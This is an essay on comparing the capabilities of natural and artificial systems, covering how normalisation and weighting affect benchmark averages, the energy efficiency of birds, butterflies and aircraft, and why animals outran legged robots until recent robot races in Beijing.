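# Task-specific and general measures of capability in comparisons of natural and artificial systems

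## What a comparison of capability needs

People compare the capabilities of natural and artificial systems to find out whether a living thing or a machine does something better. They have compared birds with aircraft, running animals with robots, and more recently human minds with AI models. Some researchers measure how well both do one task, such as covering a distance on a fixed amount of energy. Others look for a single number that ranks both overall, much as an IQ score ranks people. Many questions that sound like requests for a measurement are requests for a ranking, which depends on decisions that measurement can't settle.

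The question "Which flies better, a bird or a plane?" has no answer until someone specifies the job and the conditions. The Blackbird jet flies at nearly 2,000 miles per hour, about forty times as fast as a common pigeon at 50. But the pigeon covers 75 of its own body lengths each second and the jet only 32, according to the University of Michigan press release *Birds, bats and insects hold secrets for aerospace engineers*. The same release gives the roll rate (how fast a flyer can spin about its long axis) as about 720 degrees per second for the A-4 Skyhawk, an aerobatic plane, and more than 5,000 for a barn swallow. These figures can all be correct without settling which flies better, because a plane is better for carrying three hundred people across the Atlantic overnight and a swallow is better for catching flies over a pond in a gusty wind.

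### Terms

A *task measure* is a score on one defined job under stated conditions, such as a runner's time over 100 metres on a flat track. *Operating conditions* are the surroundings, inputs, preparation and help behind a score. For the runner, they include the wind, the shoes and the months of training. Avrin's *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities* describes how France's national metrology laboratory tries to keep these conditions equal when it tests robots and AI systems. Entrants compete at nearly the same time, so that one does not work in rain and another in sun. They also know nothing about the test course or test data in advance, because developers who know a test can build for it.

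A *general measure* is a single number meant to express ability across many or all tasks, like an athlete's points total in the decathlon. It needs *normalisation*, which puts scores in different units on a common scale, as the decathlon's tables turn seconds and metres into points. It also needs *weighting*, which sets how much each task counts towards the total. A decathlon that counted the 1,500 metres twice would suit athletes of a different build. A system with normalised score $s_i$ on task $i$ gets the general score $\sum_i w_i s_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of that task.

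Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, uses a formula of this form in which each weight is the probability of meeting that problem. If every conceivable problem is treated as equally probable, which might seem fairest, the "no free lunch" theorems apply and no method does better on average than any other. Hernández-Orallo finds this assumption implausible, since a problem and its opposite do not occur equally often in the real world. The theorems still imply that an average has to favour some problems over others if it is to separate systems.

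Normalisation is easy to forget when scores already look alike. In the later chapter *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo points out that it makes no sense to average 90% on ImageNet (image recognition) with 72% on Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) or with 570 points in Pac-Man. The first two scores are both percentages, but they are no more comparable with each other than with the Pac-Man score.

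*Pareto dominance* holds when one system is at least as good as another on every measure considered and better on at least one. A van that carries more than another, burns less fuel and goes just as fast dominates it, whichever of these the buyer cares about most. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A grip test has high construct validity as a measure of hand strength but very low validity as a measure of stamina.

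### How the choice of reference reverses a ranking

Suppose system A scores 2 and 8 on two tasks, system B scores 8 and 2, and higher scores are better. The tasks have different units, so an evaluator divides each score by a reference system's score on the same task, then takes the arithmetic mean of the results.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, divided by A's scores | 1 | 1 | 1 |
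| B, divided by A's scores | 4 | 0.25 | 2.125 |
| A, divided by B's scores | 0.25 | 4 | 2.125 |
| B, divided by B's scores | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever system is the reference, the other looks more than twice as good. The result reverses because the choice of reference changes how much each task counts. Dividing by A's scores makes a raw point worth 1/2 on task 1 and 1/8 on task 2, so task 1, where B is strong, counts four times as much as task 2. Dividing by B's scores makes task 2 count four times as much as task 1. Dividing by a reference system's scores always gives the most weight to the tasks on which that system scores lowest.

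In comparisons with machines, the reference is often a person, and this choice also affects how much each test counts. Dividing a machine's scores by human scores makes long multiplication dominate the result, because people are very bad at it. Hernández-Orallo prefers to express a machine's score as a percentile of human scores rather than divide it by the human average. Even then, the importance of each test depends on how much people differ on it. Where human scores are close together, a tiny improvement moves a machine ahead of most people.

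The classic source on this problem is *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986), which concerns averages of computer benchmark results. Its remedy is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. This is √(2 × 8) = 4 for A and √(8 × 2) = 4 for B. Dividing the scores by those of a reference system divides both products by the same amount, so the two systems tie under any reference.

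That tie is not neutral, because it depends on two choices. The first is a judgment about what matters: the geometric mean gives equal credit for equal percentage changes, so going from 2 to 4 on one task counts as much as going from 8 to 16 on the other. The second is to give the tasks equal exponents. With an exponent of 0.6 on task 1 and 0.4 on task 2, A gets about 3.5 and B about 4.6.

The hidden weighting can be severe. Suppose one computer runs a short program in 1 second and a long one in 1,000 seconds, while another takes 10 seconds and 100 seconds. Their geometric means are identical, about 31.6 seconds, but a user who runs each program once waits 1,001 seconds on the first machine and 110 on the second. The total times are equal only for a user who runs the short program 100 times for every run of the long one. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a computer-architecture textbook,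 discusses a pair of machines with these ratios. Arithmetic means of the normalised times do no better for this pair, since they make whichever machine is the reference look 5.05 times faster.

Computer architects have argued for decades about which mean to use when summarizing benchmark results. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, tabulates a dozen earlier positions, including support for the geometric mean, for the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals) and for whichever mean one likes. He argues that the choice should depend on the purpose. If equal percentage changes matter equally, the geometric mean is right. He puts general benchmark suites in this class because nobody thinks a test program that takes 503 seconds on a machine is 4.5 times more important than one that takes 113 seconds on the same machine. If absolute savings matter, as when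 programs run one after another, the arithmetic or the harmonic mean is right, depending on what the evaluator measured. This rule is persuasive as far as it goes, but it leaves the choice to whoever states the purpose.

An evaluator could try to avoid units by ranking systems on each measure and placing one system above another if it ranks higher on most measures. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to published results for 23 language models in the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity, so the majority rule produced a cycle instead of a ranking. A search across different sets of three measures found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks removes the cycles, but adding a model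 can then reverse the order of two others, as happened in 44 subjects.

Arrow's theorem of 1950 underlies this. With three or more alternatives, no rule for merging rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible pattern of votes. But real patterns may be more regular. If the models can be placed along a single line so that each measure's ranking has one peak and falls away on either side, majority voting gives a coherent order. This condition held in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures in the study.

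### When one number is harmless

Under Pareto dominance, any sensible weighting gives the same order, so combining the measures into one number does not distort the ranking. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as of 2024, animals dominated legged robots at every body size on range, agility and robustness together. That conclusion did not require a formula for combining the measures, and Burden and colleagues found "no principled weighting" for averaging such different runners.

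Dominance depends on which measures are on the list, though. A petrol tank refills about ten times faster than digestion can process food. If the list includes refuelling speed, petrol-driven robots do better on at least one measure and are no longer dominated.

A single number is also harmless for a user whose weights are known. A courier firm that can price a minute of delay and a kilowatt-hour of electricity can rank a cyclist and a drone by cost per parcel. That ranking is correct for the firm but of little use to a mountain rescue team.

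The choice of formula sometimes makes little difference in practice. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how AI models handle long texts, combines three category scores for each of 26 models. Replacing the harmonic mean with the ordinary or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places. Small changes like these are expected when models that are strong in one category tend to be strong in the others. In the worked example, though, A and B each do better where the other does worse, so the weights determine which ranks higher. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which ranks organisations on how efficiently they use AI, treats a disagreement between the ordinary and geometric means as a sign that a strong score is offsetting a weak one.

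A single score for capability is misleading when each system is better than the other at some tasks and nobody has stated how much each task counts. Birds are better than planes at some tasks and worse at others, and the same is true of people and most machines.

### Tasks and abilities

Weights are hardest to state when nobody knows which tasks a system will face. Hernández-Orallo therefore separates two kinds of evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation scores a system on the job it was built for, and he thinks it is the right kind for specialised systems, such as those in engineering or medicine. Ability-oriented evaluation tries to measure the properties that let a system do well across a range of tasks, such as reasoning or learning from examples. He wants it for assistants, household robots and other systems that users will adapt to jobs their designers never saw. No list of task scores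 can cover those jobs in advance, and success at one task can be a poor guide to the next. Hernández-Orallo notes that computers passed the best human chess players in the late 1990s but took about twenty more years to pass the best Go players, and did so with a completely different method.

A drawback of this approach is that abilities cannot be observed directly. A stopwatch can measure a sprint time, but reasoning has to be inferred from exercises that somebody judged to require it, so the results depend on construct validity. Hernández-Orallo describes a 2003 program by Sanghi and Dowe, under 1,000 lines long, that averaged about 96 across twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. It switched between routines for kinds of question Sanghi and Dowe had already seen, and they stated explicitly that it was not intelligent. People who score well on such tests also tend to do well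 at much else, but this program did not.

More recent proposals try to define abilities more precisely. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates the demands of each test question on 18 scales and uses the ratings to predict success on new tasks. Because the scales describe the questions, they do not depend on which people or machines take the test. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) also argues for measuring abilities, but would report them as a profile with several dimensions. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is the extreme case of the opposite approach, measuring the broadest ability with a single score for an agent across every computable environment.

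### Organisms and machines

Most of these problems already arise when comparing two aircraft, but comparing an aircraft with a bird adds others. An animal has to grow from a single cell, find its food, repair its own body and carry everything it needs to reproduce. Robots are free of such constraints, which is why Burden and colleagues call the lead of animals over robots "particularly galling". A machine has a factory, a fuel supply and a mechanic. The evaluator has to decide whether to include that outside help in the machine's operating conditions, and scores rarely reflect that decision.

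The systems being compared may also be unable to take the same test. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory (2016)* describes this problem only for AI systems, whose capabilities often do not overlap even though comparing them seems to require identical tests. It proposes developing a theory of tasks good enough to relate results from different tests, which would also be useful for animals. A dolphin and a bonobo, for example, need different equipment to attempt the same puzzle. Meertens and colleagues make a similar point about crows and octopuses, whose bodies and social lives differ so much that even the measure of success differs. A low score may then reflect the equipment more than the animal's ability. Psychologists describe this as a gap between competence (what a system is able to do) and performance (what it does in a particular test).

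Human exams can overstate a machine's capability. Hernández-Orallo gives reasons not to apply them directly to machines, including that developers can train a system for the particular test, and that the machine may draw on far more data than a person does and on uncounted human labour, such as labelling examples. He also objects that "AI can do A and B" usually means one system can do A and another can do B. This last objection is weaker now that a single language model can attempt almost any written exam, but the others still apply.

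Finally, neither the natural nor the artificial systems were optimized solely for the measure used to compare them. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) makes this caveat about its own figures for flying animals and machines, none of which evolved or was built purely for fuel economy. One record-setting aircraft had to carry a person, and an albatross's body has many functions besides flight.

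## Energy efficiency of flight in animals and aircraft

In December 2019, the research group AI Impacts began comparing evolution with engineering, one design problem at a time. Evolution has produced efficient flyers and intelligent animals, and engineers have been trying to build both. The group hoped that comparisons on older problems, such as flight, would help predict how AI will compare with human minds. *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (AI Impacts, 2019) lists 32 candidate problems, including flying, swimming, jumping, adhesiveness, toxicity and liver function.

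For each problem, AI Impacts wanted to know how long engineers take to reach half of evolution's best performance, then to match, double and triple it. It also asked what the progress curve looks like around the point where engineers match evolution, and how much energy or mass their first matching designs need. Finally, it asked how long engineers then take to find a more efficient design, and how closely their first successful designs resemble natural ones. Similar answers across many problems would be a reason to expect the same pattern in AI. The project's page, *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, still has a notice that there are no results yet, but the group published a study of flight in December 2020 and revised it in October 2022.

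### Two animals and ten machines

AI Impacts scored each flyer by the distance it covers per unit of energy and by its mass times that distance per unit of energy. The group acknowledged that flight has many other aspects, such as hovering, turning and taking off.

The group chose the entries informally, beginning with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. Both animals are famous for long journeys but have very different bodies. These three scored surprisingly close together on mass times distance, so the group looked for machines that save fuel. It found the Gossamer Albatross, a human-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel, and the Spirit of Butt's Farm, a model plane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol. It also included a paramotor (a paraglider whose pilot wears a propeller) and, "for reasons that are now obscure", several ordinary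 planes. The solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S was added in 2022 because it stood out as very efficient. There was no second search for efficient animals, so the comparison is between the best of ten machines, some of them picked for their likely scores, and the best of two animals.

| | Mass | Distance per energy (m/kJ) | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.6 g | 100,000–600,000 | 0.065–0.36 |
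| Wandering albatross | 5.9–12.7 kg | 240 | 1.4–3.0 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 184–397 tonnes | 0.0021 | 0.39–0.83 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, as listed | 75 kg | 1,490 | 111.7 |

A kilojoule is roughly the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, according to AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020). On that much energy, a monarch butterfly flies 100 to 600 kilometres, an albatross 240 metres and a 747 about two millimetres. The Zephyr, the most efficient machine, is listed at 1.5 kilometres, so the butterfly flies roughly 200 times as far.

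The butterfly figures are very rough. AI Impacts could not find a metabolic rate for monarchs in flight, so it used one from another kind of butterfly, and it assumed that monarchs spend 50% to 85% of their time soaring on air currents. But even with no soaring, the same estimates give about 100 kilometres per kilojoule, so the butterfly would still lead on this measure.

The order changes when efficiency is measured as mass times distance per unit of energy. The Zephyr then beats the albatross about 50-fold, and the 747 beats the monarch butterfly. A heavier flyer needs more lift, which takes more energy, so it travels less far per unit of energy. Multiplying distance by mass takes into account that it also moves more mass. If we take the middle of each range, a 747 weighs about 480 million times as much as a monarch but uses only about 170 million times as much energy per metre, so it is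 nearly three times as efficient per kilogram.

The right measure depends on its purpose. A biologist who wants to know how far an animal can travel on one meal needs distance per unit of energy. A freight company needs mass times distance per unit of energy, counting only the mass of the cargo. The physicist David MacKay assumed in *Planes II* that cargo makes up about a third of the mass of a full 747 freighter. Counting only cargo would reduce the 747's score to about 0.2 kg·m/J, and an albatross would score zero because it carries no freight.

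The older planes in the study give a rough answer to the project's question about how long engineers take to catch up. At the midpoints of their ranges, the Wright Flyer of 1903 scores 0.042 kg·m/J, the Vickers Vimy, a bomber from the end of the First World War, scores 0.17, and the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter, scores 0.38. The monarch butterfly's score of 0.21 falls between those of the two warplanes. If these planes are typical of their time, engineers matched the butterfly between fifteen and forty years after the first powered flight.

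### The physical limit

Biologists and engineers often use the *cost of transport*, the inverse of the second measure. It is the energy used per unit of weight per unit of distance. Weight is a force, and force times distance is energy, so the result is a pure number. In *Extreme Endurance Migration* (2010), the biologist Anders Hedenström writes it as $P/(mgU)$, where $P$ is power, $m$ mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $U$ speed.

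In level flight at a steady speed, lift equals the flyer's weight, $mg$, and thrust equals drag. The ratio of lift to drag, $L/D$, depends on the flyer's shape. It is also the number of metres that a glider travels forward for each metre it sinks. Drag is therefore $mg$ divided by $L/D$, and the work of pushing against it over a distance $d$ is drag times $d$. An engine or a muscle turns only a fraction $\eta$ of its energy into useful push, so the energy needed is

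$$E = \frac{mgd}{\eta\,(L/D)}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{md}{E} = \frac{\eta\,(L/D)}{g}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain the flyer's mass, so size affects this measure only through its effects on shape and propulsion.

The formula works well for the 747. MacKay gives a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 for an early model and an efficiency of about one third for jet engines, so the score should be 18 × ⅓ ÷ 9.8, or about 0.61 kg·m/J. *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (Fernandez 2020) instead calculates the score from the plane's fuel consumption, 10.77 kilograms per kilometre, and the middle of its range is also 0.61.

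A propulsion system's efficiency cannot exceed 1, so an aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio of 60, about that of the best competition gliders, can score at most 60 ÷ 9.8, or roughly 6 kg·m/J. Even with perfect motors, the Zephyr's score of 111.7 would require a ratio of about 1,100, which is enough to glide halfway round the world from an altitude of 18 kilometres with the motors off.

### How the Zephyr got its score

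The Zephyr is an uncrewed aircraft with a 25-metre wingspan that flies in the stratosphere. During the day, its solar cells power the propellers and charge the batteries, which keep it flying overnight.

AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) shows the calculation behind the score. The aircraft carries 24 kilograms of batteries that store 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or about 37,600 kilojoules in total. It once flew 56,000 kilometres without landing. Dividing that distance by the stored energy gives 1,490 metres per kilojoule, and multiplying by the aircraft's 75 kilograms gives 111.7 kg·m/J.

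The calculation uses the distance of the whole flight but the energy of a single battery charge. AI Impacts also gives the length of the flight as 26 days, which was the previous record. The flight lasted 64 days, according to the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022), the announcement that AI Impacts cites for the distance. The sun therefore recharged the batteries on about 64 mornings, and the calculation omits that energy.

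With this method, the score rises every day the aircraft stays up. Jackson reports in *AALTO Zephyr 8* that the Zephyr's engineers are aiming for flights of 200 days. A flight that long would roughly triple the score without any improvement in the aircraft.

The company does not disclose how much energy the batteries hold, so a more realistic figure has to be estimated from the design. *General Design Considerations for Solar-Electric High-Altitude Long-Endurance Aircraft* (Bierig, Nikodem and Rothe, 2024) gives typical values for such aircraft. Its drag figures imply a lift-to-drag ratio of about 27, and the motor, wiring and propeller together convert about 57% of the electrical energy into propulsive work. With these values, the formula gives about 1.6 kg·m/J, which is a seventieth of the listed score and within the albatross's range.

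Even this comparison overstates the Zephyr's efficiency relative to the 747's, because it counts only the electricity from the Zephyr's solar cells but all the chemical energy in the 747's fuel, including the two thirds that the engines waste. The solar cells in the example design convert 28% of the sunlight that reaches them. If sunlight counted as the Zephyr's fuel, its score would fall below 0.5, slightly lower than the 747's.

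AI Impacts' rule was to exclude energy from the sun and wind for every entry. This is reasonable for anyone who pays for fuel, since sunshine is free. But under this rule, an aircraft that gets all its energy from the sun after launch has almost no energy use to count, so its score mostly reflects how long it stayed up.

The correction also changes the monarch butterfly's lead over the machine that flies farthest per kilojoule. At 1.6 kg·m/J, a 75-kilogram aircraft covers about 21 metres per kilojoule, less than the 32 metres covered by the model plane Spirit of Butt's Farm. When the monarch is compared with the model plane instead, its lead grows from 200-fold to between 3,000-fold and 20,000-fold, as in the 2020 version of the study.

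### The albatross and the wind

Before adding the Zephyr to its list, AI Impacts found that the albatross beat the 747, then the best machine on mass times distance per unit of energy, by a factor of roughly 2 to 8. The lower figure compares the bird's worst score with the plane's best, and the higher figure compares the bird's best with the plane's worst. The factor of 8 is too high, because the 747's worst score combines the fuel consumption of a real flight with the weight of a plane carrying no passengers, cargo or fuel. The albatross still leads at the lower figure. Adding the Zephyr, without counting the sunlight it uses, gave aircraft a 50-fold lead.

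Counting only the energy an animal's body uses makes the albatross look more efficient. In *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, Fernandez (2020) divided the bird's average ground speed, 12 metres per second, by the rate at which its body uses energy in flight, about 50 joules per second. This calculation omits the energy the bird takes from the wind. Albatrosses get much of their energy by *dynamic soaring*, climbing and diving between the slow air near the waves and the faster air above. In *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance* (2025), Maywar, Phillips and colleagues stress that the motion of the surrounding air or water strongly affects how much energy an animal uses to move.

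Much of the albatross's efficiency comes from the wind. MacKay gives the bird a lift-to-drag ratio of 20, which would limit it to 2.0 kg·m/J in still air even if its muscles were perfectly efficient. Real muscles turn perhaps a quarter of their energy into work, which would lower the score to about 0.5, slightly worse than a 747's.

A bird that flaps all the way allows a better comparison between muscles and engines. The bar-tailed godwit, a shorebird, flies 11,000 kilometres nonstop from Alaska to New Zealand in about eight days. Hedenström models its range by assuming that it burns a fixed fraction of its current weight each hour, starting with 1.21 kilograms of fuel for every kilogram of lean body. Under these assumptions, the bird burns about one part in 13,900 of its weight per kilometre. If all the fuel is fat, which holds about 40 megajoules per kilogram, the godwit scores roughly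 0.35 kg·m/J, a little over half the 747's figure.

Solar aircraft quickly overtook the godwit in flight duration. When Hedenström wrote in 2010, the longest flight by a solar aircraft was 82 hours, less than half the godwit's time, and he thought the bird far ahead of anything people had built. A new Zephyr stayed up for 14 days that July. The current record is just over 67 days, according to AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025). However, the godwit leaves Alaska with all its fuel on board, while the Zephyr recharges from sunlight each day.

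With these corrections, the flyers' scores are fairly close together. In 2020 AI Impacts noticed that all the scores for mass times distance fell within a factor of 100, while those for distance alone spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. It suggested that the narrow band was "natural for some reason" and that more effort would not easily produce much higher scores. AI Impacts removed this suggestion from the 2022 version, where the Zephyr's score lay far outside the band, but the suggestion was probably right. A flyer that draws no energy from its surroundings can raise its score only through better shape or propulsion, and neither has much room to improve. MacKay calculated that two leading ideas for improving planes, smoother airflow over the wings and a body that blends into them, would reduce the energy needed to move a given weight a given distance by only 7.5% and 9% respectively.

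### Constraints on evolution

AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence of what engineers or evolution could achieve, because the sample is small and the animals and aircraft in it served purposes besides saving energy. Animals or aircraft optimized directly for these measures might do far better.

Gavin Taylor, replying to the AI Impacts announcement, argued that evolution also works under constraints that engineers do not face. Organisms must feed and reproduce, and they rely on organic chemistry at ordinary temperatures. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, so an animal will rarely be the best possible at any one task unless its survival depended heavily on that task. Taylor advised engineers to look to biology mainly for efficiency, because resources are scarce in most environments.

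These constraints matter when judging how good a design is. A godwit that comes within a factor of two of a jet's efficiency, and that also grew from an egg and can reproduce, is an impressive design. The constraints matter less for predicting what machines will do, because engineers building AI don't have to meet them either. A jet can carry four hundred people partly because it doesn't have to reproduce.

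### "General flight"

Alexey Guzey's satirical essay *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* mocks the idea that machines will not matter until they can do everything an animal can. Its narrator regards birds as the only "general flight" machines and planes as narrow specialists. He points out that an eagle can throw a goat off a cliff, which no plane has done, and that a cuckoo chick can push its rivals' eggs out of the nest. Readers may object that such feats have nothing to do with flying, but the narrator insists on "real-world performance" and dismisses speed and altitude as random benchmarks. He concludes that pigeons will still carry messages and hawks will still hunt for decades, and he can't see planes changing war, business or travel.

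The joke works because most of the failures are real and the conclusion is absurd. Planes changed war and travel without being able to catch goats, because moving people and bombs over long distances doesn't require it. Similarly, a long list of things that people can do and AI cannot is poor evidence that AI will have little effect, unless the valuable jobs depend on those things.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo argues against people who think transformative AI must be far away because engineers cannot reproduce some important property of the brain, such as learning from little data. He says evolution tends to produce intricate and efficient designs even where a cruder one would serve human purposes, so the brain would look just as intricate if a simple but much larger artificial network could do the same work. To make their case, sceptics have to show both that AI needs the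 property and that engineers will not find it soon.

Kokotajlo imagines similar doubts about flying machines in the late nineteenth century. Nobody understood how birds soared or controlled their flight. Planes did not need to soar, and inventors soon solved the problem of control. He also collected data on old engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power per unit of weight.

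He cites the AI Impacts table to show that planes succeeded despite being much less energy-efficient than birds. Planes do travel less far per unit of energy, largely because they are heavy, but per kilogram a 747 is more efficient than a godwit. This weakens his example, but his argument doesn't depend on it, since planes also succeeded without flapping their wings or taking off from rough ground.

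The analogy between planes and birds is little evidence that machines will take over what animals do, despite the title of Guzey's essay. Hawks still hunt, and pigeons lost most of their message-carrying work to the telegraph and the radio. Planes mainly took passengers from ships and trains, and made new journeys possible. Their history does show that a machine can be enormously valuable without matching an animal's full range of abilities.

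The comparison with flight does not show that human jobs can be divided between machines and people as the work of flight was. Planes fly between runways that people built, and people load them, repair them and direct the traffic. An office job may be harder to split if the part a machine cannot do is involved in every other part. Kokotajlo accepted that such an argument could be good. For example, an AI that learned slowly might make many expensive mistakes before it could run a company, and what it had learned might be out of date by then. But he was not convinced, partly because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need the energy efficiency of birds.

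Flight is also a single example, and people picked it knowing that the engineers had succeeded. Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and wants a wider study of attempts to build things that evolution had already produced. AI Impacts' list of 32 problems would be a good place to start. Some of them, such as liver function, look much less encouraging for engineers, since the lasting treatment for a failed liver is still a transplant.

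## Running speed and robustness in animals and robots

Walking and running machines took longer than aircraft to compete with animals. In April 2024, Burden and colleagues considered it uncontroversial that animals ran better than legged robots. Their review examined why, given that engineers already had motors more powerful than muscle and frames stronger than bone. By the end of August 2026, robots in Beijing had beaten the human records for 100, 400 and 1,500 metres and for the half-marathon. These races tested speed on a prepared surface, but few of the other abilities in which animals led.

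### Range, agility and robustness

Burden and colleagues compared whole runners on three measures. One is *range*, the distance a runner can cover on its own in a particular environment, which depends on the energy it carries and its cost of transport. A robot called Ranger made the longest walk by a legged robot on a single battery charge, covering 65 kilometres in 31 hours with half the cost of transport of a walking person. But Ranger needed a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it. An average person also has enough body fat to keep walking long after Ranger's batteries run down.

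*Agility* is the ability to reach and cross the surfaces in a runner's environment. Measures of it include speed, jumping height and turning rate. In 2024, robots were approaching the speeds of similar-sized animals on regular ground, but animals were still faster at every size, and their lead was larger on loose or uneven ground. Animals also jumped higher than robots of similar mass and changed direction much better.

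*Robustness* is how well a runner keeps its range and agility when its body or surroundings change. A rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight without tiring, and many lizards and insects shed a tail or a leg to distract a predator. Robots did far worse with a heavy load or a damaged limb. Some animals cross ground with bumps taller than they are, while robots designed for flat ground could cross such terrain slowly at best.

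The review's conclusion that animals Pareto-dominated robots on these measures was based more on judgment than on measurement. According to Burden's commentary on the review, *Why can animals outrun robots?*, the group had planned to score named robots and animals on specific metrics. They dropped the plan partly because the available metrics for range, agility and robustness missed differences that seemed obvious, and partly because they did not want to "dunk on" other roboticists by publishing how badly each robot did. They placed the runners on coarse scales instead. The gap in 2024 was probably wide enough for coarse scales to show which runners were ahead, but such scales can't show exactly when a robot catches up on one part of agility, such as speed.

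### Why better parts did not make a better runner

Burden and colleagues tested whether animals run better than robots because they have better parts. They compared five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control.

| Subsystem | Where animals led | Where machines led |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Fat supplies about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram |
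| Frame | Bone has a fine structure that resists cracks | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff as bone for its density, and about 10 times as strong |
| Actuation | Muscle produces 2 to 5 times as much torque (turning force) per kilogram as a motor without gears | Motors produce at least 10 times as much power per kilogram |
| Sensing | A person has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors, and a robot has a handful of sensors | Strain gauges can detect much smaller deformations |
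| Control | Brains have vastly more neurons and connections than artificial networks of a similar type | Signals take at least 1,000 times longer in nerves than in a network cable |

Some of the animals' advantages are smaller than they look. Suitable gears and springs can close the torque gap between motors and muscle in larger robots. Fat's 50-fold advantage over batteries in energy per kilogram also shrinks, because motors can turn more than 90% of their electricity into movement and muscle fibres only about 30% of their energy. On those figures, fat provides about 17 times as much movement per kilogram as a battery. Burden accepts that this remaining advantage explains much of the difference in range when a runner cannot refuel. The advantage disappears if there are power sockets or petrol stations along the route.

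Burden and colleagues concluded that, with few exceptions, engineered parts matched or beat biological ones. They did not average the scores because they had no principled way to weight them. A motor has ten times the power of muscle but can have only a fifth of the torque, so an average would depend on how much each quantity matters to the runner. That could differ between a cockroach climbing through leaves and a horse on a racecourse. An average would also have been a poor predictor of running ability, because the animals ran better even though many of the machines' parts were better.

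To test whether inferior parts could explain why robots lag behind animals, Burden and colleagues imagined a cyborg with the best parts: body fat for fuel, a carbon-fibre skeleton, muscles, sensors all over its body, fast cables and an enormously complex artificial brain. They suspected that roboticists still could not make it run like an animal. Even in a simulation with unbreakable frames, ideal motors and perfect information, they expected it to be less agile and robust than real animals. If so, the difficulty lies in combining the parts. This argument by elimination relies on expert judgment about an experiment nobody has done. It has some support from a parasitic wasp that can fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons, which shows that at least some agile movement does not need a big brain.

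Combining parts is hard because a change to one affects the others. A bigger battery adds range but also weight that the legs must carry. Two parts can also do things together that neither can do alone. A motor connected to a joint through a spring can be powerful and still give way when the ground pushes back. Engineers cannot try every combination, since a robot with 20 design choices and 10 options for each has 10²⁰ possible designs. They also lack good measures of agility and robustness for judging which designs are improvements.

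Burden thinks this lack of measures is especially important. Once engineers know how their machine will be judged, they can use prototypes, optimisation and machine learning to improve its score. He thinks the scores for separate parts were the wrong target because they did not predict how well the whole machine would run. A race tests the whole machine, but only for speed over one course.

### The half-marathon in Beijing

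The first half-marathon for humanoid robots took place in Beijing in April 2025. The winner took 2:40:42, and only six robots finished. On 19 April 2026, a robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won the second race in 50:26. The human record, set by Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda in Lisbon a month earlier, is 57:20, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026).

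Another Honor robot finished in 48:19 but did not win, because a person was steering it by remote control. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) confirms that the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised this robot's time to about 57:59. A remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to beat Lightning.

The factor of 1.2 was chosen to influence what engineers build, not to estimate how much time a human operator saves. An official quoted in Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) said it was meant to encourage work on autonomous navigation, which robots will need in everyday settings. The remote-controlled robot covered the distance nine minutes faster than Kiplimo, but its adjusted time was 39 seconds slower than his.

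In the race described in *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026), remote-controlled robots finished about as often as autonomous ones. Of the 102 teams, 47 finished, 18 autonomously and 29 by remote control. About 38% of entries were autonomous, so roughly 46% of teams in each category finished. Better teams may have been more likely to choose autonomy, so these figures do not show that human steering was useless.

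The course had slopes, curves and narrow sections, but the robots did not have to navigate unfamiliar ground. Beijing Municipal Government (2025) had announced that each team would have an assistant to help with course mapping and communications. Teams rehearsed on the course, and support crews followed the robots during the race, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). Near the end, Lightning crashed into a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to set it upright.

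The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in the same article that the robots had a map and people "don't know where the track is." This overstates the difference, since elite runners also race on marked roads closed to traffic and can study the route beforehand. But a person could also follow signs along an unfamiliar road and avoid anyone who stepped into it, and the race times don't show that the robots could do the same.

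### The August games

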